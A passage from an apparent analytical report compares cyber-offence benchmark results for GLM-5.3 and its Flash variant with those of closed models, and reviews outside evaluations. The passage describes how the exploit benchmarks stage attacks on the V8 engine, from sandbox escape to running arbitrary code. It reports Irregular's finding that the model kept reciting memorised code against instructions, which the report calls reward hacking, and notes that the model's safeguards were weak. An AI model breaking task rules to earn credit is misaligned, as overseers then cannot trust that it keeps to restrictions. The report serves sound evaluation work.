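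The grader runs the finished input on two versions of the program, one from just before the repair and one from just after. Both versions contain checks that force a crash when the program misuses memory. The input must crash the old version but not the new one, which shows that it triggered the right flaw. The score is the percentage of tasks solved. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a vulnerability from a public report.

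The score depends heavily on how much information the model is given. The CyberGym paper, as cited in noze's *GLM-5.3*, reports that the same agent solved 3.45% of tasks without the description, 9.36% with it, and 17.12% when it also had the repair and a record of the crash. Z.ai does not state which version it used, but it was presumably the standard one, which provides only the description.

In *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the model starts where CyberGym ends, with an input that already triggers a flaw, and has to produce a working exploit. The targets are ordinary programs, the Linux kernel, and V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each target holds a secret string, called a flag, that an ordinary user isn't allowed to read. To get it, the model has to make the target run code with privileges the model shouldn't have. A second AI agent then reads the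 record of the attempt and rejects any exploit that used a flaw other than the assigned one.

The score is the number of tasks a model solves within a time limit, which was two hours in the original study. The researchers switched off standard defences, such as the random placement of programs in memory, for that study's main test. When they switched the defences back on and repeated the tasks each model had solved, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 45 of its 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120. An ExploitGym score from the main test therefore overstates how often a model would succeed against a well-configured computer.

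ExploitBench has only 41 tasks, all of them V8 bugs, but measures how far the model gets with each. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, leave the browser engine's defences on and show the model the code change that repaired the bug. They divide an attack into 16 steps in five tiers:

1. The model's input reaches the faulty code.
2. It triggers the bug.
3. It gains control of some memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain such bugs.
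4. It reads or writes memory outside the sandbox.
5. It redirects the program and finally runs code of the attacker's choosing.

Software checks every step. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for example, the grader hides a random number in memory, which the exploit must retrieve. The model has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one tool call. It makes three separate attempts at each bug and gets credit for any step it completes in at least one. The headline score is the share of steps completed, averaged over the 41 bugs.

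### GLM-5.3 against GLM-5.2 and the closed models

The *GLM-5.3* model card has the following scores, with the Anthropic column relabelled here for a reason explained below.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, % of tasks solved | 84.5 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 2 hours | 105 | 29 | 80 | 181 | 216 |
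| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 6 hours | 130 | 39 | 120 | 247 | 293 |
| ExploitBench, average % of steps | 54.4 | 24.4 | 40.0 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

GLM-5.3 placed first on CyberGym but effectively tied with Mythos 5. Its lead of 0.7 percentage points amounts to about 11 of the 1,507 tasks. Each model attempted each task once, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.9 points. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, another Chinese model, scored 83.3%. GLM-5.3 solved about 110 more tasks than GLM-5.2, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

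The exploit benchmarks show a much clearer difference between the models. GLM-5.3 solved 3.6 times as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.2 in two hours, but fewer than half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes a similar pattern between earlier models. Scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and only newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym showed a large gap in exploit development.

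The model card labels the Anthropic column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", and Axios and SC Media UK also compare GLM-5.3 with Fable 5. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* and news.baeke.info's (2026) summary of Z.ai's launch post attribute the same figures to Mythos 5.

Mythos 5 is the correct model name for the cyber rows. Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos 5 scored 83.8% on CyberGym and 78% on ExploitBench with its safeguards off. It gives no cyber results for Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with safeguards added. When the safeguards detect a possible cyberattack, they pass the request to the weaker Opus 4.8, so Anthropic considers Fable 5 nearly identical to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. The system card does not cover ExploitGym, but Fable 5 is very unlikely to have solved 181 of its tasks, because Opus 4.8 solved only 80.

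On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 was better at writing exploits than what Anthropic offered to the general public at the time. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. The safeguards on Fable 5 flagged 407 of 410 attempts, so an ordinary customer would have got roughly the performance of Opus 4.8, which scored 40.0% to GLM-5.3's 54.4%.

The ExploitBench figures come from somewhat different set-ups. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic used the benchmark's own software, and its 78% appears to come from runs in which that software prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. Lee and Brumley found that such choices can affect results. GPT-5.5 reached the third tier on 13 bugs with the plain software and on 20 in OpenAI's own programming tool. But it produced at most one complete exploit in either set-up, so the difference in set-ups probably does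 not explain most of GLM-5.3's 24-point deficit.

An average of 54.4% could come from two different kinds of model. Nine of the 16 steps come before the escape from the sandbox, so a model that completed all nine on every bug and then stopped would score about 56%. Another model could reach the same average by taking over the browser engine completely on some bugs and barely starting on others, and it would be far more dangerous. Mythos 5 ran its own code on more than half of the bugs, but Z.ai's card does not include the equivalent number for GLM-5.3.

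Z.ai also did not explain why it used 869 ExploitGym tasks when the published benchmark has 898. The card does not state whether the defences were off or whether a second agent checked which flaw each exploit had used. That check can change a score substantially. In the original study, Z.ai's older GLM-5.1 captured 11 flags, but only four through the assigned vulnerability.

### The time limit on ExploitGym

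Z.ai applied the two-hour and six-hour limits on ExploitGym attempts to an estimated time rather than the actual running time. It calculated how long each model would have taken to generate its output at a standard speed, then added the time spent on other work, such as running programs. It took the speeds from measurements by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. GLM-5.3's speed was 115 tokens per second. Two rival Chinese models that Z.ai also ran were much slower, Qwen3.8 Max at 47 and Kimi K3 at 40.

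This method removes the effect of a slow server on the day of the test, but it lets a faster model do more reasoning. At 115 tokens per second, GLM-5.3 could write up to 828,000 tokens in two hours, while Kimi K3 could write only 288,000 at its slower speed. The actual totals would be lower because running programs also took time.

| Model | Most tokens in 2 hours | Tasks solved | Most tokens in 6 hours | Tasks solved |
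|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 828,000 | 105 | 2,484,000 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 288,000 | 36 | 864,000 | 70 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 338,400 | 14 | 1,015,200 | 26 |

After two hours, GLM-5.3 had solved 2.9 times as many tasks as Kimi K3. Comparing GLM-5.3's two-hour result with Kimi K3's six-hour result is a fairer test of skill, because the token limits are then almost equal. On that comparison, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks and Kimi K3 solved 70, a ratio of 1.5. Much of GLM-5.3's apparent advantage therefore came from speed. Even this comparison is rough, because different models divide text into tokens differently.

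Speed matters to a customer who pays for a hosted model and wants an answer the same afternoon. It is a weaker guide to a downloaded copy, whose speed depends on the owner's hardware. An attacker with a slow machine could also leave it running for a day. Lee and Brumley limit turns instead of time because, they argue, time limits mix a model's ability with the speed of its provider.

The card gives no standard speed for GLM-5.2. This hardly affects the comparison with GLM-5.3, because the two models have the same base and size and should run at similar speeds. Even if GLM-5.2 had run at only a third of GLM-5.3's speed, the fair comparison would be between its six-hour total of 39 tasks and GLM-5.3's two-hour total of 105.

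### How security training raised the scores

Axios reported that Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments during post-training. Vulnerability discovery suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check the result. The model might receive a program with a flaw, read the code, guess where the flaw is and try an input. If the checker confirms that the input triggers the flaw, training makes the model more likely to repeat those steps. After many thousands of attempts, the model gets better at following data through a program, testing a guess and recovering from a wrong one.

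A model can also learn to satisfy the checker without doing the task. Z.ai used records of the model's attempts to find such shortcuts and close them, according to news.baeke.info. It took similar precautions in the tests. For CyberGym, it removed each project's revision history, where the model might have found the repair, and limited the model to a few essential websites.

Z.ai had added training tasks about finding flaws, yet the scores for exploiting them multiplied. Both skills require understanding exactly what a program does to memory. Exploiting a flaw takes many more steps than finding one, so the long engineering tasks in the same round of training may also have helped. Z.ai could have separated the two effects by training a second copy of the model without the security tasks, but it has not published such an experiment.

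According to news.baeke.info, Z.ai interprets the results as showing that the model improved fastest where it had been furthest behind. This is partly because GLM-5.2 had already solved 77.2% of CyberGym, so no successor could double its score. Exploitation improved less when measured by failures. GLM-5.3 failed about a third fewer CyberGym tasks than GLM-5.2, but only about 9% fewer ExploitGym tasks in two hours, and it still failed most of the ExploitGym tasks.

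The rise on CyberGym had also begun well before August. The public leaderboard, as noze read it on 18 August, listed GLM-4.7 at 23.5%, GLM-5 at 43.2% and GLM-5.1 at 68.7%. GLM-5.3 was not listed, and its score came only from Z.ai's announcement. On ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues had measured just four successes for GLM-5.1 in May, although they used a slightly larger set of tasks and wall-clock time.

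Another risk is that a model may have read about old vulnerabilities in training. The flaws in CyberGym became public between 2017 and April 2025. In 2025, Wang and colleagues compared older and newer flaws and found no strong sign that earlier models had benefited from memory, but this doesn't rule it out for GLM-5.3. The risk is lower for the exploit benchmarks because complete exploits for their bugs are rarely public.

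### The search for unknown vulnerabilities

Z.ai also reported a field trial on current software, which avoids the problem of memorised answers. It said the trial found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. According to SC Media UK, they affected software including operating systems, browser engines and network protocols. The oldest dated from 1981, according to news.baeke.info.

Chinese security teams did the searching, and experts reviewed the findings. Z.ai's public disclosure ledger lists who submitted them, and noze copied the main totals on 18 August:

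| Submitted by | Findings |
|---|---|
| Clouditera Security | 1,364 |
| NASP laboratory, Tsinghua University | 325 |
| AOSP laboratory, Nankai University | 212 |
| nsfocus, a security company | 205 |
| Others | 330 |

Clouditera alone submitted 56% of the findings. These teams brought their own expertise and probably their own tools, so the total reflects the work of both people and models. noze described the numbers as those of a disclosure programme, "not of a model". Some of the teams had been working with Z.ai since GLM-5.2, so some of the findings may have come from the older model.

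SC Media UK and news.baeke.info describe 1,097 of the flaws as medium-to-high severity, while Axios reported that more than 1,000 were high or critical. The ledger is consistent with Axios's report, since its critical and high entries total 1,097, or 45% of all findings. It is unclear who assigned the ratings, and finders have some incentive to rate their discoveries as severe.

On 18 August, 53 of the 2,436 findings were public, so outsiders could inspect only about 2% of the evidence. The other 2,383 were under embargo, meaning the finders were withholding the details. Embargoes are standard practice and normally give the software's maintainers time to repair a flaw. Publishing thousands of unrepaired vulnerabilities would have been reckless.

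Anthropic (2026) keeps a similar dashboard for flaws found with its own models. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects to their maintainers, who had repaired 629 of them to Anthropic's knowledge. The flaws had also received 733 official identifiers. These figures can't be compared directly with Z.ai's 53, because Anthropic counts a flaw as disclosed once it has told the maintainer, whereas Z.ai's 53 are the flaws no longer under embargo. A repair shows that someone outside the company took the report seriously, but only about 12% of Anthropic's reports had led to one, so slow progress through Z.ai's ledger does not mean that its findings are false.

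The ledger can show that teams working with Z.ai registered many findings, and each one that becomes public will give outsiders something to check. The ledger cannot show how much the model contributed. To show that, Z.ai would have to publish how many candidates the model proposed, how many the experts rejected and how many hours the experts spent. The rejected share can be very large. According to noze, agents in an open search described in the CyberGym paper produced 759 crashes in repaired software, from which people confirmed nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 is a much stronger model than those agents and its rejected share may be much smaller, but the ledger does not include rejected candidates.

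### Flash beside GLM-5.3

Flash scores close to the larger model on general tests, and sometimes higher. The table combines Z.ai's published scores, the Artificial Analysis index that Eden AI lists for both models, and further launch results for Flash compiled in CometAPI's *Technical Specifications of GLM-5.3-Flash*.

| Test | Kind of task | Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, August version | A mixture of general tests | 57 | 60 |
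| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering | 63.4 | 66.9 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Work on a command line | 84.3 | 88.2 |
| NL2Repo | Writing a whole program from a description | 56.3 | 58.0 |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 48.8 | 48.2 |
| Toolathlon Verified | Using software tools | 78.4 | 73.0 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional work, on a rating scale | 1773 | 1769 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Difficult academic questions | 55.3 | 62.5 |
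| CyberGym | Reproducing vulnerabilities | none found | 84.5 |
| ExploitGym, 2 and 6 hours | Writing exploits | none found | 105 and 130 |
| ExploitBench | Progress through an exploit | none found | 54.4 |

The index figures are comparable only with each other because Artificial Analysis later changed its index. By November, its page for Flash showed a score of 28.

GLM-5.3 is modestly ahead of Flash in programming and further ahead on academic questions. Flash is slightly ahead in business workflows and clearly ahead in using software tools. Flash is also much better at programming than GLM-5.2, which scored 46.2 on DeepSWE.

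Z.ai's documentation for *GLM-5.3-Flash* contains no cyber score. The benchmark chart on the official model card covers six tests, none of them on security, according to a list by a contributor to the model's Hugging Face page. A third-party copy of the card has notes on how Z.ai ran eight evaluations, none of them a cyber benchmark. By contrast, Z.ai had included three cyber benchmarks in the main table for GLM-5.3.

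### Was Flash less dangerous?

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 over its cyber capabilities but released Flash at once, which suggests that Flash was less dangerous. Z.ai had just promised a careful release and would have looked careless if it then gave away an equally capable model two days early. It had also promoted GLM-5.3's cyber scores, so it might have promoted Flash's too if they had been good. And it had released GLM-5.2 in June without announcing a safety review, so it may have been comfortable with cyber skill at that level.

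The general scores cannot confirm this or show that Flash is as dangerous as GLM-5.3, because Z.ai's table for GLM-5.3 includes models with similar general ability but very different ExploitGym scores.

| Model | Terminal Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE | AutomationBench | ExploitGym, 2 and 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 88.2 | 66.9 | 48.2 | 105 and 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | 67.5 | 46.7 | 36 and 70 |
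| Opus 4.8 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 41.0 | 80 and 120 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 86.6 | 56.6 | 39.8 | 14 and 26 |
| Flash | 84.3 | 63.4 | 48.8 | none found |

Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.8 Max score within two points of each other on all three general tests, yet Opus 4.8 solved more than four times as many ExploitGym tasks in six hours. Differences in speed and test conditions may explain some of that gap. Even so, a prediction of Flash's ExploitGym result based on its general scores would have to allow for anything from Qwen's total to GLM-5.3's.

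According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's Opus 5 is comparable to Mythos 5 on many evaluations and ahead on some, but weaker at cyber offence, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. Flash could also be weaker at cyber offence than its other results suggest, since it has its own base model and Z.ai has not said whether its post-training included security tasks.

Flash's score on CyberGym is somewhat easier to guess, because all eight models in Z.ai's table scored between 77.2% and 84.5%, including Qwen3.8 Max at 78.5%. Given how well Flash programs, it would probably score near that range too. Flash may therefore be fairly good at reproducing known flaws, but its ability to exploit them is much harder to estimate.

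The missing exploit scores are weak evidence that Flash would do poorly on those tests. A company can leave out a result because it is poor, because it never ran the test or because the result would distract from the product. Z.ai was selling Flash as a cheap model for visual and professional work, and high exploit scores would have led people to ask why it had no safety review. Low scores would have helped Z.ai justify the immediate release, but it didn't publish any.

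The release dates have other possible explanations. The anonymous trial of Flash had finished, and its popularity gave Z.ai a commercial reason to launch quickly. Z.ai had already announced that the GLM-5.3 weights would follow on 28 August. If it expected the review to end well, holding Flash back would have delayed any added risk by only two days. That reasoning would have held even if Flash was not weak, but not if the review had found a serious problem.

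Even a weaker model could be useful to an attacker if it is cheap enough. At hosted prices, a user could run Flash about nine times for the cost of one similar job with GLM-5.3. Wang and colleagues gave each model a single attempt per ExploitGym task and noted that more attempts might raise the success rate. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the same benchmarks on Flash's published weights, so the scores needed to judge it do not have to come from Z.ai.

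## What outside testers found after the weights were released

Outside testers largely confirmed Z.ai's account of how well GLM-5.3 writes exploits. CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute both ran ExploitBench and got scores near or above the one Z.ai had announced. Anthropic found the model almost as successful as Mythos Preview, a closed model it had given only to selected defenders in April. The newest closed models remained well ahead. Flash drew much less attention, and its only reported outside result is one attack on Chrome in a test by Anthropic. As of 6 October, nobody had publicly linked a serious real attack to GLM-5.3.

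### The gap before GLM-5.3

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on cyber tasks in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models from the first nine months of 2025.

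The lower figure for GLM-5.2 comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. The model had five attempts at each task and matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which are both four months older. People with three years' experience or less could do most of the tasks, and only eight needed an expert with ten years or more.

The higher figure comes from simulated networks, which AISI calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also could not tell whether the model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track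 of a long plan.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar conclusion, placing the model's cyber abilities level with Opus 4.6's. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's plainly malicious questions, but none of the ten exploit-writing tasks in a separate test of its safeguards.

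Later in July, the two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together and published the results. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2, and reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. But it failed to run its own code on any of the 41 ExploitBench bugs, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20.

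Just before GLM-5.3 appeared, an open model could occasionally take over a small, badly defended network, but the best open models could not finish a browser-engine exploit. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made a large jump in cyber ability in April, and AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its July figures whether open models would repeat it.

### ExploitBench in other hands

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, a judgement that Fasano and colleagues quote in their analysis for Anthropic. CAISI also estimated that the model was about four months behind leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

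CAISI scored GLM-5.3 at about 9.8 of 16 steps (61%) on ExploitBench, compared with the 8.7 steps (54.4%) Z.ai had announced. Both figures appear in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news article about a third evaluation on the same benchmark. Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the government agency IPA, published that evaluation on 30 October.

The Japanese institute's first result for GLM-5.3 was an average of 0.61 of 16 steps, far below its predecessor's 2.80. The institute read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 bugs. The model might have written good exploits for some of them, but it received no credit because it had not submitted them.

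The cause lay somewhere in the software that passes tasks and tool results to the model. A model like GLM-5.3 writes out long reasoning before it acts, but the logs contained that reasoning for only 6.4% of the exchanges. The institute explicitly switched on the reasoning mode, kept the reasoning it received, and sent earlier reasoning back to the model at the next turn. It made all three changes at once, and the average rose to 8.34 steps. 日本時事新聞 reports that the institute could not say how much each change had contributed.

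| Tester | Attempts counted per bug | GLM-5.3, % of steps | GLM-5.2, % of steps | Opus 4.8, % of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | unclear | 54.4 | 24.4 | 40.0 |
| CAISI | best of three for GLM-5.3 | about 61 | 21.4 | 38.1 |
| Japan's institute, first set-up | one | 3.8 | 17.5 | 32.6 |
| Japan's institute, revised set-up | one | 52.1 | 21.0 | not retested |

Apart from the faulty first run, the three testers' results agree well. All three found that GLM-5.3 scored far above Opus 4.8, and both outside testers' results support Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score.

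Scoring probably explains much of the remaining difference. CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each bug, while the Japanese institute normally made only one. A model that completes a step half the time has an 87.5% chance of completing it at least once in three attempts. The choice of software also matters, as the faulty run showed. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it used an option that prompts a model to continue if it stops early, and it may have done so again. Time limits cannot explain the difference, because ExploitBench limits the number of turns instead.

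The Japanese evaluation also reports how many bugs GLM-5.3 exploited at different levels, while Z.ai's announcement gave only an average. GLM-5.3 gained control of some memory inside the browser engine, or got further, on 31 of the 41 bugs. It reached the top tier on eight and ran code of its own choosing on seven. GLM-5.2 reached the top tier on none and Opus 4.8 on one. The drop from 31 to eight is consistent with Z.ai's admission, which KrASIA reported at launch, that the model was weaker at deeper exploitation than at finding and confirming flaws.

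The institute estimates that the whole run cost $679 in usage fees and took about 74 hours. The fees come to $17 per bug, or $97 for each bug on which the model ran its own code, less than the cost of a specialist's working day.

The institute cautioned that it tested only the V8 engine. A real browser has further barriers around the engine, so controlling V8 does not give an attacker control of the computer. The bugs were also already public, and the model may have seen discussions or even exploits of them in training. The grader checks whether an exploit worked, but not which flaw it used. The tests could also understate a model's abilities, because an attacker can change the tools, the hints and the number of attempts. A low score under one set-up therefore does not prove that a model lacks an ability. If the institute had stopped at its first result, it would have reported that GLM-5.3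 was much less dangerous than GLM-5.2.

Outside scores for GLM-5.3 seem to be available for only one of Z.ai's three cyber benchmarks, ExploitBench. When the model launched, Baptista and Chen noted that nobody had independently verified any of the results. Z.ai still appears to be the only source for the timed ExploitGym results and for the CyberGym score, on which it based its claim to match the best closed models.

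### Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview

Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's analysis on 29 September. They concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, an ability Anthropic had first announced in Mythos Preview five months earlier.

Ariel Blanco's article *GLM-5.3*, written for the hosting company Donweb, reports that GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If the two models had equal ability and the attempts were independent, a gap of six or more would still appear in over half of such comparisons, so the test does not show that Mythos Preview was better.

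Anthropic probably used ExploitBench, because 410 attempts would be ten at each of that benchmark's 41 bugs. If so, Anthropic's result also agrees with the Japanese one. At a 12% success rate, 41 single attempts would produce about five complete exploits, and the Japanese institute saw seven.

Anthropic's near-tie was between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model from April. Z.ai's own table compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a later and stronger model, which led it by 78.0% to 54.4% on ExploitBench. CAISI's July score for Mythos Preview was 57.2%, close to what Z.ai announced for GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 had therefore roughly caught up with Mythos Preview but was still well behind Mythos 5.

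Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and it benefits commercially if customers and governments come to see open models as dangerous. CAISI, the Japanese institute and Z.ai itself all reported capabilities similar to those Anthropic found, so accepting its capability findings depends less on trusting Anthropic. Its safeguard numbers have less independent support. Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3's safeguards failed in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while Claude models' safeguards held against the same techniques.

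The testers judged that the weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, but acknowledged that the same abilities can help defenders secure their systems. They cited Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A capable open model could let people Anthropic did not select do the same kind of work.

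AsiaOne covered both Anthropic's findings and a later evaluation by the security firm Irregular, but its coverage included no rebuttal from Z.ai. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Irregular's report.

### Irregular's attack scenarios

An exploit is usually one part of an attack. An intruder may also have to find a way in, move between machines, recover from mistakes and get the data out. Irregular tests these skills with CyScenarioBench, a set of multistage attacks that are based on real incidents and run on simulated networks. It had already tested GLM-5.2 with this benchmark, shorter technical tasks and open-ended searches for flaws in real software. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did best on the short tasks.

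Irregular published its evaluation of GLM-5.3 in late October. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the firm used Z.ai's officially released checkpoint and that the model completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. In those three, it used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, found other routes when it needed them, coordinated work on several machines, and wrote and repaired its own scripts. Irregular had not recorded a better result for an open-weight model, and GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks.

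GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, a modest score beside that of the best closed model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. AsiaOne cautions that the two tests were not identical. GLM-5.3's score also doesn't show how reliable the model was, since a scenario counts the same whether the model finished it on every attempt or after many failures. Reliability matters less to an attacker who can fail unnoticed, and so may need only one success, than to one who faces alert defenders and may not get a second try.

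Irregular then looked at how the model reached its answers. In one set of tests, researchers planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had used code memorized during training, which it could compare with the altered version. Sometimes this gave it an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a finding the model had already made.

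No rule forbade this, and Irregular has seen closed models do the same. But it makes tests with planted flaws a poor guide to how well a model finds new ones, because a model has no clean version to remember when the flaw has been in the program from the start. The same concern applies to CyberGym, which uses well-known open-source projects. Z.ai took precautions against the model looking up the repairs, but these don't affect what it already knows. It is unclear how much memory raised the model's CyberGym score, because Irregular's planted flaws are easier to spot from memory than flaws that were there all along.

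In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly recited code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular interprets this as reward hacking, in which a model earns credit while breaking a rule the task was meant to enforce. A developer that rewards correct answers in training without checking how the model reached them could strengthen this behavior.

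Irregular's finding matters most to people who want to use GLM-5.3 for legitimate work. If a company tells the model to examine one server and leave another alone, the finding is a reason to doubt that the instruction alone would keep the model off the second server. According to Pogorelec, Irregular advised organisations to test whether the model keeps to restrictions before giving it wider access, and to monitor its reasoning as well as its actions.

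### Four months behind, or six to seven

Outside estimates of how far GLM-5.3 lags behind closed models differ. CAISI put the lag at about four months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many cyber tests. GLM-5.3 ranked first among open models on that index and matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

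The difference between the two estimates matters because the jump that AISI described falls inside it. CAISI's estimate of four months, counted back from the launch of GLM-5.3, leads to April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, which would mean that an open model had roughly reached the new level of ability. Barry's estimate of six or seven months leads to January or February, the time of Opus 4.6 and before the jump, which would mean that the open model had not reached that level.

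Both estimates of the lag could be right for the tasks they cover. GLM-5.3 looks strongest at writing exploits, where it nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test. It was much further behind the best closed model in Irregular's scenarios, which require long planning across a whole network. The lag an index finds therefore depends on how much weight it gives each kind of task. The shorter estimate is more relevant to someone worried about exploits for browsers and similar software.

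### The one reported test of Flash

Anthropic also tested Flash, which built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's API prices, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026). This suggests that the smaller model was not harmless, but the account is second-hand. The article summarises a report by the news site The Decoder, and Le Fil IA uses AI agents to write its articles and publishes them without a human reading them first.

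At Flash's list prices, $20.40 buys between 41 million and 136 million tokens, depending on the mix of token types. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for a full run at its simulated company network, so Flash worked at length here rather than reciting a known exploit in a few lines.

A single success shows that Flash can do this at least sometimes, but not how often. Le Fil IA does not report how many attempts failed, whether the $20.40 covers them, how much help the model received or whether the attack got past the browser's outer defences. The $20.40 therefore can't be compared with the $97 per completed exploit in the Japanese test of GLM-5.3, a figure that includes the cost of every failure.

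No outside tester appears to have published an ExploitBench, ExploitGym or CyberGym score for Flash, so its place between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 is unknown. The gap is strange because Flash is cheaper to test. The ExploitBench run that cost the Japanese institute $679 with GLM-5.3 would cost perhaps $75 with Flash if it used a similar number of tokens. But institutes with limited time tend to examine the most capable model first, and Z.ai had drawn their attention to GLM-5.3 by delaying it.

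### Evidence of real misuse

By 6 October, more than five weeks after the GLM-5.3 weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* cites Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, for this. Later news coverage of the Irregular and Japanese evaluations also mentions no confirmed attack using either model.

Versions of GLM-5.3 without its restrictions were already circulating online by the end of September, according to Le Fil IA, a sign that some people may be preparing attacks. This is stronger evidence than the fine-tuned copies listed on the model's Hugging Face page, whose purpose was unclear. But people make unrestricted versions for many reasons, including defensive work and curiosity, so their existence doesn't show that anyone has attacked a real target with one.

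The Japanese institute mentioned reports of attackers who installed and used an open-weight model in a cloud system they had broken into. 日本時事新聞 does not identify the model. The case shows that the method is practical and that some attackers don't have to pay for hardware.

The lack of attributed attacks is evidence against the most alarming prediction, a visible wave of attacks in the first weeks, but it is much weaker evidence against quieter use. A victim's logs may preserve an exploit without showing which model, if any, helped write it. When criminals misuse a hosted model, the provider can find their requests and announce that it has closed the accounts. Nobody holds such records for a private copy of GLM-5.3 or Flash, so investigators would have to seize the attacker's machine, find the model's files on a hijacked server or get a confession. Careful attackers also spend weeks or months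 in a network before doing anything noticeable.

### What these tests can show about Z.ai's review

All of these evaluations came after the review ended. They can show what sort of model Z.ai released, which allows some inferences about the two weeks before.

Z.ai announced its scores for writing exploits on 14 August, before the promised hardening was done. CAISI's later score was higher than Z.ai's, and the Japanese one was only slightly lower, with a stricter way of counting attempts. Differences in the test software could hide a small loss of ability from the hardening but not a large one, so Z.ai either did not try to remove the model's skill at writing exploits or did not succeed.

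It is harder to infer from refusals that the review achieved little. The released model refused none of Irregular's 13 offensive scenarios, but Z.ai wanted GLM-5.3 to help with authorised security testing, and a simulated attack with no stated criminal purpose can look just like that. CAISI had seen the same pattern in GLM-5.2, which refused openly malicious questions but complied with exploit-writing tasks. Anthropic's failure rates are stronger evidence because it set out to test the safeguards themselves, but they have no baseline. If the safeguards would have failed every time on 14 August, a failure rate of 64% in some tests two weeks later would be an improvement, though a poor one.

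Tests on a downloaded copy also do not cover Z.ai's request screening and reasoning monitor. Z.ai may have spent much of the two weeks improving these, but that work would not show up in Irregular's results.

Outside tests also cannot show what Z.ai knew. Its reviewers may have missed the weaknesses that Anthropic found a month later, or they may have found them, decided that refusals in an open model would not last anyway, and gone ahead on the announced date. The released weights would be identical in both cases. To tell which happened, an outsider would need Z.ai's test records, or a copy of the model as it stood on 14 August to run through the same tests as the one released on 28 August.

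## How observers read the release policy

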